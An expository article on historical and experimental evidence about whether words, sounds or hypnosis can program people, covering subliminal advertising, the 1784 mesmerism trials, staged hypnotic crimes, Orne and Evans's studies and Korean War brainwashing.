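# Claims that words or sounds can program the human mind, and what the evidence shows

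## What it would mean to program a mind with words or sounds

Since at least the 1780s, people have believed that the right words, sounds or images can make a person think or act as directed. They have attributed this power in turn to mesmerists, hypnotists, advertisers, rock musicians and, most recently, persuasive AI systems.

Claims that words or sounds can program the mind take several forms. In one, the message is hidden, such as a phrase that appears on a cinema screen for a fraction of a second or a sentence recorded backwards under a song. A message is subliminal if it is too brief, too faint or too well masked to perceive consciously. In another, a hypnotist gives a command and the subject carries it out automatically. In stories about trigger phrases, someone plants a response in a person, who then lives normally until the cue arrives. Some sellers of audio recordings promise that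 particular tones will put the brain into a chosen state.

People also use these ideas to explain their own behaviour. In *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, Brannon and Brock imagine a dieter who suddenly leaves a film to buy buttered popcorn, a rock fan who says cruel things to their mother without meaning them, and a smoker who keeps failing to quit and passes billboards on the way to work. All three could use a hidden message to explain why they did something they did not want to do.

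### Four tests

Words influence people, but the stories above depend on a much stronger claim. The programming claim is that an input makes people think or act in a specified way, reliably, lastingly and regardless of their own judgement. An input can meet some parts of this definition and not others, so each of the four parts needs its own test.

1. A specified result. Whoever sends the input names the thought or act in advance, and that thought or act follows. A tone that leaves one listener calm and the next one irritable has an effect, but nobody has programmed anything with it.
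2. Reliability across people. The input works on nearly everyone, and not only on an unusually responsive minority.
3. Independence from judgement. The input works even on people who would refuse if they thought about it, including those who know what the sender is up to.
4. Durability. The result outlasts the moment. The customer still wants the drink in the shop next day, and the sleeper agent still answers the cue next year.

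Some everyday cases come close to programming. A shout of "Fire!" in a crowded theatre has a specified result and works on most of the audience, but it works by giving them a reason to leave, and anyone who can see that the shout is part of the play stays seated. Fluent readers who look at a word in their own language cannot help reading it, so the word has a reliable effect that does not depend on judgement. That effect stops at understanding, though. A person who reads "buy popcorn" understands it but is still free to dismiss it. Words do have automatic effects, so the dispute is about whether those effects extend to belief and action.

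The popular theory of subliminal messages and its critics disagree most about whether a message can bypass a person's judgement. Brannon and Brock quote a consumer researcher, Saegert, on the popular theory that a subliminal message is strong *because* it is weak, since it avoids the screening that people apply to things they notice. They contrast this with the argument of another researcher, Moore, that stronger sights and sounds will overwhelm a signal too faint to notice, and that people can control their responses anyway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth*, a teaching unit on subliminal messages, separates the question of whether people perceive things outside awareness from whether that perception changes what they think, feel or do. The unit treats the perception as well established and allows for some small, conditional effects on attitudes. It calls these "a far cry"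 from the loss of free will, or actions against their values, that people fear.

Most ordinary influence does not meet the judgement test for programming. Persuasion offers reasons or information that a person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is closer to programming because it deceives people or gets around their judgement, but the target of a con can still become suspicious and walk away. Priming, in which earlier exposure to one thing changes the response to another, can happen without the person noticing the connection, and how far its effects extend is an empirical question.

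Suggestion is the closest thing to programming a mind. Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion*, define a suggestion as a communication indicating that a person will experience a specific response as involuntary, such as an arm that seems to rise by itself. That feeling is often genuine, but the person may still have been able to stop the act. Suggestion also doesn't work equally reliably on everyone, because people vary greatly in hypnotizability, meaning how strongly they respond to a standard set of hypnotic suggestions. By the usual convention, 15 to 20 percent of people count as highly suggestible, another 15 to 20 percent as low, and the rest fall in between.

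### How many people believe it

In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, claimed to have raised snack sales at a cinema by flashing subliminal messages, but he later admitted faking the study, as Scientific American recounts. *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) reports that 41 percent of Americans in one survey knew of subliminal advertising nine months after the story broke, and that awareness had reached 81 percent by the early 1980s (Zanot, Pincus and Lamp, 1983). More than 68 percent of the people who knew the term, or about 55 percent of everyone asked, thought that subliminal advertising worked.

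Rogers and Seiler, in *The Answer is No* (1994), put the share of American adults who believed in subliminal advertising at three-quarters or more. Their figure covers people who believed that advertisers deliberately create subliminal messages and use them to sell products, and someone can believe this without believing that the messages work. Because the wording had changed, this figure and the earlier one do not show a trend. The belief has lasted, however. Magda Osman, a psychologist at Queen Mary University of London, concluded from a 2019 study that subliminal advertising still exists in people's minds.

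The most useful wording for hypnosis comes from a 2006 survey by Green and colleagues of 280 students in Australia, Germany, Iran and the United States. Lynn and colleagues report that 44 percent accepted a statement describing someone in deep hypnosis as "robot-like" and automatically doing anything the hypnotist proposes. They also report that 36 percent agreed that subjects cannot resist suggestions during hypnosis, and 49 percent were wary of hypnosis "because it means giving up free will to the hypnotist". Lynn and colleagues, who include Green, call the belief that people cannot resist a myth.

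Students don't represent the general public, and agreeing with a vivid statement on a questionnaire takes little conviction. *What the public think about hypnosis and hypnotherapy* (Krouwel, Jolly and Greenfield, 2017) reviewed 31 studies from 1996 to 2016, about half of them on undergraduates. It found that most people reject the idea that a hypnotist can hypnotize someone against their will. However, 11 of the 12 studies that dealt with control during hypnosis found a tendency to attribute it to the hypnotist. Some samples endorsed both the statement that hypnotic responses are irresistible and its opposite, and the review reports only a "slight tendency" to believe the hypnotist has control.

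More recent surveys seem to show milder views of hypnosis, though they asked different questions. *A National Survey of Clinical Hypnosis Views and Experiences* (Palsson, Twist and Walker, 2019) found that only 12.8 percent of 1,000 American adults had a negative view of clinical hypnosis, which is hard to reconcile with half the population fearing the loss of free will. In Poland, Baster, Polak and colleagues (2023) found "mild misconceptions". *Phenomenological-control framing of suggestion-based interventions* (Sanger and Pietras, 2026) reports that these misconceptions were more common among people who had never encountered hypnosis and among those interested in the paranormal.

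When people say that a message "works", they may mean that it works on somebody else, which makes these numbers harder to interpret. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect: people tend to think that the media sway others more than themselves. A voter and a neighbour may each believe that a slick advertisement will fool the other but not themselves, and at least one of them must be wrong. *The Subliminal* reports that in May 1958, at the height of the subliminal scare, people who had heard of the technique split evenly on whether it was ethical, yet 69 percent said they would watch television programmes anyway. The third-person effect may help to explain this result, if those people expected the technique to control others but not themselves.

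Osman's participants similarly judged that advertisers and political campaigns used psychological research to manipulate them unconsciously, but that they still chose freely when they bought things or voted. They thought hypnotherapy and placebo treatments influenced them more strongly. These answers cover only the half of the third-person effect that concerns oneself. Testing the full effect requires asking the same people the same question about others.

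Brannon and Brock suspect that belief in subliminal manipulation lasts because people like to blame outside causes for results they regret. They point out that this can be tested, since the belief should then be stronger for disappointing products and for enjoyable but unhealthy ones, such as cigarettes and rich food. An encyclopedia entry, *Advertising, Subliminal*, suggests instead that people so hate the thought of acting without the experience of choosing that they never ask whether it is feasible. Both explanations are speculative, and they are compatible.

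### How to test it

Finding out whether the claim is true requires an experiment, no matter how many people believe it. To test the cinema story, the Association for Psychological Science suggests randomly assigning patrons to see either a hidden message that encourages them to buy snacks or a neutral message, and then measuring snack sales. The patrons who see the neutral message are the control group. Without them, the experimenter could mistake the effect of a hot evening for an effect of the message. Random assignment matters because the experimenter might otherwise compare a Friday crowd with a Monday one.

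Neither the audience nor the staff should know which message is running, since a popcorn seller who knows may try harder to sell. This precaution, called blinding, guards against the expectancy effect, a change caused by believing that a treatment works rather than by the treatment itself. Expectancy effects in this field can be large. Lynn and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment in which David Wilson suggested to people that the room was turning red and then secretly gave it a faint red tinge. After seeming to experience the suggestion, they scored substantially higher than a control group on later tests of suggestibility. When Wickless and Kirsch repeated the procedure in 1989, 73 percent of their participants scored as highly hypnotizable, compared with the usual 15 to 20 percent.

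Participants also try to be helpful, so they respond to demand characteristics, which are cues to what the experimenter hopes to see. "Did you notice the image that didn't belong?" is a much stronger cue than "Describe what you saw." To check for this effect, hypnosis researchers ask some people who respond poorly to suggestion to fake being hypnotized. They then secretly film both the fakers and the suggestible participants, leaving each person apparently alone with a taped voice. The fakers tend to respond less once they think they are alone. Many of the suggestible participants keep responding, which is good evidence that they were not just performing for the experimenter.

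If twenty teams test a phrase that does nothing, about one of them will get a statistically significant result at the usual threshold by chance. That team's paper is more likely to be published than the other nineteen. This tendency, called publication bias, makes effects look larger than they are. Newspapers can add to the problem. Brannon and Brock complain that the press publicizes a first positive result on subliminal influence and the public accepts it, even when other researchers fail to reproduce it.

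The remedy is replication, or running the study again, preferably with different researchers. Wilson's red room study shows why using different researchers matters. Two later studies reproduced his result, and Wickless and Kirsch were authors of both. A third study, by a separate team, did not reproduce it.

If an effect survives all this, its size shows whether it amounts to programming or only influence. Suppose 100 people hear a plain request and 60 grant it, while another 100 hear the same request with a special phrase added and 65 grant it. The phrase has produced a net gain of five people in a hundred, though it might have won over ten and put off five. If it programmed people, nearly all 100 would have agreed, but 35 refused. A seller who advertises a "65 percent success rate" is including the 60 who would have agreed without the phrase.

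A five-point difference is also hard to detect. With 100 people in each group, it could easily be due to chance, and an experiment needs nearly 1,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A jump from 60 percent to almost everyone would usually show up with about two dozen per group. Testing the strong claim therefore takes few participants, and a phrase isn't programming people if careful researchers need thousands of them to find out whether it has any effect.

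When an outcome is a score rather than a yes or no, researchers often report an effect size called d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose d = 0.35 and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If one person is picked at random from the treated group and one from the control group, the treated person scores 0.35 standard deviations higher on average, but the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation √2 times that of individual scores. The treated person therefore scores higher with probability Φ(0.35/√2), or about 0.60, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A treatment with no effect would give 0.50, and d would have to be about 3.3 for the treated person to score higher 99 times in 100.

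## Mesmerism, hypnosis and crimes blamed on suggestion, 1784 to 1894

In 1784 a French royal commission ran blind tests of the claims of Franz Anton Mesmer, a physician who had moved from Vienna to France in 1778. Mesmer taught that an invisible fluid fills the universe and acts on living bodies through their nerves, an influence he called animal magnetism. He believed that a disturbed flow of this fluid caused all illness, so anyone who could direct it could cure any disease. He also claimed that the human body has poles like a magnet, and that the fluid could pass through doors, bounce off mirrors and travel with sound.

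Mesmer wanted official approval but would not reveal his method. In 1780 he proposed a trial to the Paris medical faculty. The faculty would assign 24 patients by lot, twelve to him and twelve to ordinary medicine, and compare only how the patients fared. It refused. In 1784 he would not let the royal commission examine his methods, so it studied his follower Charles Deslon, a Paris doctor who was willing to explain them. The commission's members included Benjamin Franklin, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly. *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism* (Donaldson, 2014) contains translations of their report and some of Lavoisier's papers.

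Deslon's patients sat in rows around a baquet, a low oak tub with iron rods sticking out of its lid, and held the rods against the part of the body that was ill. A cord linked their bodies while someone played the piano. Deslon and his assistants stared at them, pointed iron wands and pressed on their abdomens, sometimes for hours. Some patients felt nothing. Others coughed, sweated or went into convulsions. The magnetizers called these convulsions crises, and the commissioners saw them last more than three hours. A word or a glance from the magnetizer could rouse even patients who lay exhausted, and the commissioners admitted that he seemed to have great power over his patients.

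### The blind trials

Deslon wanted the commission to judge magnetism by its cures. The commissioners refused, because many sick people recover without treatment, and looked for immediate effects on the body instead. They first tested themselves, sitting at a private baquet once a week for up to two and a half hours, and none of them felt anything they could attribute to magnetism. They then tested fourteen sick people, and five seemed to respond.

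The reactions that most needed explaining came from three poor patients. The commissioners, reflecting a prejudice of their own class, attributed this partly to the patients' ignorance. But they also noted that a patient who is paid to cooperate may expect to please the investigators by showing an effect. Psychologists would now call this an example of demand characteristics.

Lavoisier saw that the commissioners had to separate the effects of the magnetizer's actions from those of the patient's belief in them. He planned to magnetize people without their knowledge, and to convince people they were being magnetized when they weren't. In an early test, a physician named Jumelin magnetized eleven people using his own version of the method, and only one, a woman, responded. With her eyes open, she felt heat wherever he pointed. When blindfolded, she felt it in the wrong places, and she felt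 about the same heat and pain when he did nothing.

Deslon told the commissioners that a magnetized tree would affect any sensitive person who stood under it. He chose the test subject himself, a boy of about twelve. At Franklin's house in Passy, near Paris, Deslon magnetized an apricot tree while the boy waited indoors under supervision. The commissioners then blindfolded the boy and led him to four other trees, which he hugged for two minutes each. Deslon stood far away, pointing his stick at the apricot tree, and the commissioners stood between him and the boy to prevent signals.

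At the first tree, about 27 feet from the apricot, the boy sweated, coughed and complained of a headache. At the second, he felt dazed. At the third, he said he thought he was getting close, though he was now 38 feet away. At the fourth, 48 feet away, he lost consciousness and his limbs went stiff, and Deslon had to revive him on the grass.

Deslon replied that all trees are naturally magnetic and that his presence had strengthened the effect. The commissioners answered that, if so, no one sensitive to magnetism could safely walk into a garden. The boy had also sat opposite Deslon in the coach on the way there and felt nothing.

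The most complete comparison involved a linen worker whom the commissioners identified only as Mlle B. At Passy they sat her in front of a closed door and falsely told her that Deslon was magnetizing her from the other side. Within three minutes she was in a full crisis. People outside could hear her teeth chattering, and she bit her hand hard enough to leave marks.

Later the commissioners brought her to an apartment on the pretext of linen work and gave her the only free seat, in a doorway they had covered with paper. For half an hour a doctor on the other side magnetized her through the paper, from a foot and a half away, following Deslon's rules. She chatted cheerfully and said she was well. The doctor then walked in and magnetized her openly, with the poles arranged so that, according to the theory, nothing should happen. After three minutes she felt unwell, and by twelve minutes she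 had gone through a complete convulsive crisis. He told her it was time to finish and held up two crossed fingers. The symptoms left her one after another, and three minutes later she felt normal.

The commissioners concluded that imagination could produce convulsions without magnetism, but that magnetism had no effect without imagination. The trials were small by later standards, only the subjects were blinded, and the commissioners sometimes asked leading questions on purpose. But the effects were large and followed the subjects' beliefs so closely that no magnetic fluid was needed to explain them.

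As Donaldson stresses, the commissioners accepted the effects on patients as genuine, although in a secret report to the king they suspected that an occasional faked crisis set off the real ones. Bailly told the Academy of Sciences that the findings belonged to a new science of how the mind influences the body. Deslon himself conceded that imagination played the largest part and proposed that doctors use it.

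Belief could therefore make a person faint or convulse, and a doctor's word could end the attack. But only some people reacted, and the commissioners noticed that magnetism seemed to do nothing to sceptics. It was not a reliable way to program people, because its effect depended on their own judgement of it.

The secret report also records that the head of the Paris police had asked Deslon whether a man could easily abuse a woman who was in a crisis, and that Deslon said yes. A century later, French doctors and lawyers were arguing about whether a hypnotist could make his subject commit a crime.

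### From magnetism to hypnotism

Donaldson points out that Mesmer did not practise hypnosis, although "mesmerism" later came to mean that. One of his pupils, the Marquis de Puységur, found in 1784 that some people he magnetized entered a state like sleepwalking, in which they talked and followed instructions. James Braid, a Scottish surgeon in Manchester, watched a travelling magnetizer in 1841 and then produced a similar state by having people stare at a small bright object, which did not require the magnetic fluid Mesmer had proposed. In 1843 he published a book on what he called neuro-hypnotism, or hypnotism for short.

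By the 1880s France had two rival schools of hypnotism. In Paris, the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot had begun using hypnosis to study hysteria at the Salpêtrière hospital around 1878. Doctors at the time diagnosed hysteria in patients who had fits, paralyses and other symptoms but no physical damage that doctors could find. Charcot held that susceptibility to hypnosis was a feature of hysteria. At Nancy, in eastern France, the physician Hippolyte Bernheim considered hypnosis normal and explained it by suggestion.

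*Hypnotism*, an early medical lecture, reports the Nancy school's claim that 80 percent of people can be hypnotized. It also describes the Salpêtrière belief that certain physical means acted on patients directly, without involving the mind. Bernheim, of the Nancy school, agreed with the commissioners of 1784 that the effects came through the mind. But his school went much further than the commissioners by claiming that some subjects could not resist the ideas suggested to them, which does not follow from hypnosis working through ideas.

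### Staged crimes

Jules Liégeois, a professor of administrative law at Nancy, presented a paper on hypnosis and the law to a learned academy in Paris in 1884. He argued that a hypnotist could make a good subject commit a crime, citing staged crimes in which hypnotized people obeyed orders to use fake poison or unloaded pistols on others.

Doctors at the Salpêtrière also staged crimes. In June 1884 Georges Gilles de la Tourette, a follower of Charcot for whom Tourette syndrome is named, hypnotized Blanche Wittman, one of Charcot's best-known patients, before an audience that included a playwright. He told her that after she woke up she was to poison a man he called Mr G. She refused, saying that Mr G. was a nice man who had done nothing to her, and that she was not a criminal. When Gilles de la Tourette told her that Mr G. had caused her quarrel with another woman, she offered to stab or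 shoot Mr G. Gilles de la Tourette instead gave her a glass of supposedly poisoned beer and told her that she would forget who had given the order.

Once awake, Wittman remarked on the heat and offered Mr G. the glass. He said he would drink only for a kiss. She drew back, then let him kiss her, and put the glass to her own lips without swallowing any beer. He drank and fell to the floor. When someone playing an investigator questioned her, she said the beer was not poisoned and that her own sip proved it.

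This was a post-hypnotic suggestion, an order that a person receives under hypnosis and carries out after waking. *On hypnosis, simulation, and faith* (LeBlanc, 2000) traces the problem of such suggestions in France from 1884 to 1896.

Gilles de la Tourette maintained that these crimes could happen only in a laboratory, with a prepared scene. The Salpêtrière recognized only one real crime associated with hypnosis, the rape of a hypnotized person. He gave no good reason why a suggestion that worked in the hospital should fail outside it, and his experiments were much like the ones by Liégeois that he rejected.

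Wittman's behaviour is hard to interpret. She avoided swallowing the beer, perhaps because she believed it was poisoned or perhaps because she was playing the part well. She also agreed only after Gilles de la Tourette had invented a grievance for her, and people can act on a grievance without hypnosis.

Joseph Delboeuf, a Belgian philosopher and psychologist who practised hypnosis, objected that the subjects knew they were acting. A woman who is handed a pistol by a professor in front of his colleagues has good reason to assume that it isn't loaded. She may feel unable to stop herself pulling the trigger and still trust him not to let anyone die. If so, her obedience shows only that she will act out a murder for him.

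Delboeuf's objection would have applied even to a more realistic scene, since the subject could still trust the people who arranged it. Experimenters could not use a real victim, but they could give the same orders to people who were not hypnotized and see whether they also obeyed. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans made that comparison in the 1960s.

Liégeois was confident enough to plan for real trials. In *Des expertises médico-légales en matière d'hypnotisme*, he imagined a defence that blamed a theft or murder on suggestion. Experts would first establish that the accused was so hypnotizable that he could not resist criminal suggestions, and would then look for whoever had made the suggestion. But it is difficult to see how they could show that he could not resist without staging another crime, which would be open to the same objection.

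### The Bompard trial

The two schools continued their dispute in court in December 1890. On 26 July 1889, Gabrielle Bompard had invited a bailiff named Gouffé to her Paris apartment and playfully put the belt of her dressing gown around his neck. She quietly attached it to a hanging device that her lover, Michel Eyraud, had installed. Eyraud, hiding behind the couch, pulled the cord, and Gouffé died within two minutes. The couple found no money on him. They took his body towards Lyon in a trunk, left it in the countryside and fled. Bompard gave herself up in January 1890, and police later caught Eyraud.

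Bompard's lawyer argued that Eyraud had hypnotized her. Jules Voisin, a prison doctor, had hypnotized her, which made the plea more plausible. Bernheim supported the plea but had broken his leg, so Liégeois testified in his place. According to the historian Ruth Harris, Liégeois argued that Bompard had been completely unconscious of what she did. Paul Brouardel and Gilbert Ballet, medical experts who took the Salpêtrière's side, ridiculed him and insisted that murder under hypnosis did not exist. They described Bompard as intelligent and free of illness, but with an undeveloped moral sense.

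The Spectator, a British weekly, reported that the judge had received 5,000 applications for the 80 places he could allot. The court sentenced Eyraud to death and Bompard to twenty years in prison. After the verdict, The Spectator praised the prosecutor, Quesnay de Beaurepaire, for flatly denying that anyone could be mesmerized into committing crimes against their will. It argued that if he had conceded the possibility, other defendants would have tried the same plea.

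Gilles de la Tourette, in *L'Épilogue d'un procès célèbre*, claimed victory for his teachers' ideas, "definitively this time, we hope". The verdict was weak evidence for those ideas, because the jury had to decide whether Bompard was guilty and had no way to test what hypnosis can do. Harris notes that the Paris doctors pursued a conviction as vehemently as the prosecution did. But the defence's argument also had a serious gap, because even if Voisin could hypnotize Bompard in prison, that did not show that Eyraud had hypnotized her before the murder, let alone that she could not have refused him.

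The trial damaged the Salpêtrière too. Gilles de la Tourette later recalled that Charcot had told him hypnotism was now finished for ten years. *Murder under hypnosis* (1985), an article on the trial, notes that France passed a law against amateur practitioners in November 1892.

In December 1893 Rose Kamper, a former patient of Gilles de la Tourette, came to his home and shot him in the head. He was well enough to write to a friend that evening. Kamper said that hypnosis had destroyed her will and that someone had hypnotized her from a distance. Doctors judged her insane. Rumours that she had acted under hypnosis spread so fast that one of his colleagues published an account of the attack to stop them.

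### Trilby

In George du Maurier's novel *Trilby* (1894), Trilby O'Ferrall is an artist's model in Paris who cannot sing in tune. Svengali, a musician whom du Maurier drew as an antisemitic caricature, hypnotizes her and makes her one of the most celebrated singers in Europe. She performs perfectly under his direction but remembers nothing afterwards. When he dies during a concert in London, she can no longer sing.

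Ernest Hart, a surgeon, had not intended to republish his book on hypnotism, but an enlarged edition, *Hypnotism, Mesmerism and the New Witchcraft*, came out in 1896 with a note on the hypnotism in the novel *Trilby*. In the novel, Svengali gives Trilby an ability she lacks and controls her for years without her understanding what he is doing, a power no experimenter had demonstrated. English speakers still call someone with a sinister hold over another person a Svengali.

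## Tests of hypnotic control and brainwashing, 1939 to 1977, and what hypnosis research shows now

In 1939 Lloyd Rowland, a psychologist at the University of Tulsa, reported that hypnotized people would reach for a live rattlesnake and throw acid at a man's face. P. C. Young published similar results in 1952. For years, writers on hypnosis cited the two studies as evidence that a hypnotist could force people to do dangerous things.

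Unlike the doctors who staged crimes in the 1880s, Rowland used real dangers. He put a large diamondback rattlesnake in a box with a window and told two deeply hypnotized subjects that it was a coil of rope. One reached for it at once and hit a sheet of glass he could not see. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Two more subjects reached for the snake even though Rowland had not disguised what it was. Two subjects also threw concentrated sulphuric acid at an assistant after Rowland had told them how dangerous it was.

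For comparison, Rowland asked 42 unhypnotized people to pick up the snake. All but one were badly frightened and would not go near the box. In Young's study, seven of eight hypnotized subjects handled snakes and threw nitric acid, but recoiled from both when awake.

Hypnosis may not explain the difference, because Rowland and Young pressed the hypnotized subjects to obey much harder than they pressed the others. A person who is casually asked whether they would pick up a rattlesnake may take it as a question about their good sense and say no.

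### People who faked hypnosis

The psychiatrist Martin Orne and the psychologist Frederick Evans repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney in 1960. They wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more power over a subject than an experimenter already has over a volunteer (Orne and Evans, 1965, *Social control in the psychological experiment*).

Orne and Evans chose six students who could enter deep hypnosis and six who had not responded to it in at least two long sessions. Evans told the second six to fool an experienced hypnotist by pretending to be deeply hypnotized. He did not tell them what the hypnotist would ask them to do. Orne, who gave the orders, did not know which students were faking, so he could not press one group harder than the other.

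Each student sat in front of a box and began with harmless tasks, taking out a coin, a piece of chalk, a gecko and a small green tree snake. An assistant in thick gloves then put in a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill. Orne told the student to pick it up around the middle, and the experimenters silently lowered a sheet of glass across the window.

Next Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a dish and let the student watch it eat away at a halfpenny for about a minute. He told the student to snatch the coin out with a bare hand and plunge both into soapy water. While Orne washed the student's hand, the experimenters swapped the real acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne then told the student that he was furious with the assistant for getting him into this, and ordered him to throw the acid in the assistant's face.

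Orne and Evans also tested students who were awake and not pretending to be hypnotized. Orne was as insistent with one group as he had been with the hypnotized students. He copied Rowland's casual approach with another group and let those students see that he expected them to refuse. The table shows how many students in each group attempted each task.

| Group | How Orne asked | Pick up the venomous snake | Take the coin from the acid | Throw the acid |
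|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotized | Insistently | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Faking hypnosis | Insistently | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Awake | Insistently | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Awake | Expecting refusal | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The five obedient hypnotized students, awake the next day | Expecting refusal | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The sixth hypnotized student became so upset when she saw the gecko that Orne and Evans stopped her session. Another group skipped the harmless tasks, but its results mean little because the two experimenters had misunderstood each other about how hard to press the participants.

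In interviews afterwards, nearly all the students who had obeyed said they had felt safe. They found the tasks unpleasant and some were uneasy, but they assumed that responsible scientists had taken precautions. They supposed that someone had removed the snake's venom or fangs. Some doubted that the acid was real, even as they put their hands into it. Others thought the assistant would duck, and one decided that the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors.

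Rowland's argument depended on hypnotized people doing these things and other people refusing. Orne and Evans confirmed the first but found that the second was false. All six fakers obeyed the same orders without being hypnotized, so the hypnotized students' obedience is no evidence that hypnosis compelled them. The fakers had a special reason to obey, because they were trying to pass as hypnotized. But six other students, who were awake and not faking, had no such reason, and five of them put a hand in the acid and threw what they took to be acid at the assistant.

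The fakers hesitated more over the snake than the hypnotized students and threw the acid more violently, and some threw the container too. The hypnotized students sometimes missed the assistant. They said they had felt passive under hypnosis and had not worried much about the consequences. However, the assistant who rated the students' behaviour knew who was faking, which makes his comparison less reliable.

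Orne and Evans did not claim to have proved that hypnosis adds nothing. Everyone faking hypnosis complied, so hypnosis could not have raised compliance further, and groups of six are too small to reveal a modest difference. A better test would need an act that people refuse under the same pressure without hypnosis and that a researcher can safely request, but Orne and Evans had not found one. In Orne's laboratory, volunteers added up rows of random numbers, tore each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and started on the next. The experimenters tired of this before the volunteers did.

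Orne had shown the same thing more simply with push-ups. *Antisocial behavior and hypnosis* (Orne, 1962) describes how he asked casual acquaintances to do him a favour and, when they agreed, asked for five push-ups. They usually replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?"

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which did not involve hypnosis, led to the same difficulty. Milgram had volunteers give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to another person, who was really an actor. Forty psychiatrists guessed that about one volunteer in a thousand would give the maximum shock. The actual share was 30 to 66 percent, depending on the version of the experiment (Orne, 1972, *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*). People are poor judges of what others will do when an experimenter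 insists, so they can easily credit hypnosis with obedience that the experimenter would have got without it.

### The case for coercion

Several researchers continued to believe in hypnotic coercion. W. R. Wells held that a deeply hypnotized person must carry out any suggestion, and that anyone who refused had not been hypnotized deeply enough. The psychiatrist Milton Erickson disagreed, and held that anyone who committed a crime under hypnosis had already wanted to commit it. Orne pointed out that no result could count against either view.

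Their experiments did not settle the matter either. In the 1920s Young had asked subjects to pick one suggestion in advance and resist it under hypnosis, and they succeeded. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and found his subjects could not resist. Orne thought each man had probably conveyed his expectations to his subjects. Studies in which hypnotized people stole a dollar bill or took a wallet also conflicted.

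Milton Kline's 1958 experiment came closer to a real crime. He persuaded an attorney, who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law, to expose himself in what looked like a public place. The police had helped keep the public away, presumably without the attorney's knowledge. Five hypnotists took part. One failed and withdrew, and only one of the others, who already had a relationship with the attorney, got him to do it by direct suggestion. The act could have ended the man's career, which makes this better evidence than the wallets. But Kline tested only one subject, who was interested in the question, and nobody tried to persuade him without hypnosis.

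Believers also cited criminal cases, especially one from Denmark. On 29 March 1951 Palle Hardrup, who had robbed a bank the year before, shot a cashier and the manager of another bank in Copenhagen during a failed robbery. He fled on a bicycle belonging to Bjørn Schouw Nielsen. The two men had shared a cell while serving sentences for wartime treason, and had studied yoga and hypnosis there. Forty prisoners and guards gave statements suggesting that Nielsen already controlled Hardrup in prison.

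Paul Reiter, a psychiatrist who examined Hardrup at length, concluded that Nielsen had used years of hypnosis to prepare him for the crime. Reiter believed that a hypnotized person could do something out of character provided he considered it morally justified. According to Orne, Nielsen had presented the robberies as a way to pay for a movement that would save Denmark from communism and make Hardrup its benevolent dictator. If so, Nielsen gave Hardrup a reason for the crime, however delusional, and relied on his judgement more than he bypassed it.

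The Danish courts sentenced Nielsen to life in prison and sent Hardrup to an institution indefinitely. Accounts of the judgment conflict. Orne wrote that the court had refused to say whether hypnosis caused the crime. But *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), which records the decision of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers on Nielsen's human rights complaint, describes him as sentenced for planning and instigating the crimes "by various means including hypnosis". Denmark's medico-legal council had at first been unable to confirm or reject Reiter's theory, but in December 1956 it stated that another person's influence, including hypnosis, had played a part in Hardrup's disturbed state of mind. The Committee of Ministers found that Nielsen's trial had been fair, but that finding is not evidence about whether hypnosis can make someone kill.

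Orne was more impressed by a German case from the 1920s. A neighbour befriended a lonely schoolteacher, hypnotized him, and extracted money from him for years. To test his power, the neighbour reportedly gave the teacher a posthypnotic suggestion to shoot himself in the left hand. The teacher shot himself in the left elbow and thought it was an accident. Orne could find no convincing motive apart from the suggestion. But the story came largely from what the teacher recalled when a doctor later hypnotized him, and people under hypnosis can lie or invent memories without realizing it.

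These cases involved long and intense relationships, and Orne found no documented case in which a hypnotist had compelled a stranger to commit a crime. He considered this significant because hypnotizing a responsive person takes little skill, anyone can learn the technique from a book, and plenty of dishonest people have. If hypnosis gave them control over strangers, the police should have seen many such crimes.

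By 1972 Orne was comparing the influence of hypnosis to that of a couple of drinks or pressure from friends. A person may do something under hypnosis that they would otherwise avoid, partly because they and the hypnotist both believe the hypnotized person is no longer responsible. This influence is real, but Orne thought pressure from friends was probably more effective.

### Brainwashing after the Korean War

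While psychologists argued about hypnosis, American newspapers took up the fear of "brainwashing". The journalist Edward Hunter introduced English readers to the word in 1950. It translated a Chinese expression, and he used it for how China's new communist government remade people's opinions. The Korean War had begun that summer. Captured American airmen later confessed on film to dropping germ bombs, and 21 American prisoners refused to go home when the war ended.

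The 21 were fewer than one in 200 of the surviving American prisoners, after an indoctrination programme that had lasted months or years. About 4,400 prisoners returned, and some 2,700 had died in captivity. Many Americans still took the 21 as proof that the Chinese could replace a man's beliefs. Some of the 21 had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear going home, and at least one, Clarence Adams, a Black soldier, said he had stayed because of racism in the United States. Most of the 21 eventually returned.

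The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953 about their treatment in the camps. The Chinese separated officers from enlisted men and broke up groups of friends. They held back letters, especially comforting ones, and rewarded informers, so that men stopped trusting each other. Prisoners sat through lectures and then had to discuss them in groups and criticize themselves. Small acts of cooperation, such as signing a petition for peace, brought better food or privileges. Schein found that the programme got many men to cooperate in some way but changed the political beliefs of very few.

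In Hong Kong, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through harsher treatment inside China. He reported his findings in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). In the prisons, cellmates who were further along in their own "reform" shouted at a new arrival for days until he confessed. His captors then rewarded him for each improvement in the confession. Some of the Westerners came out repeating their captors' views, and a few kept them. Most changed back, often with guilt and confusion, once they were among people who disagreed.

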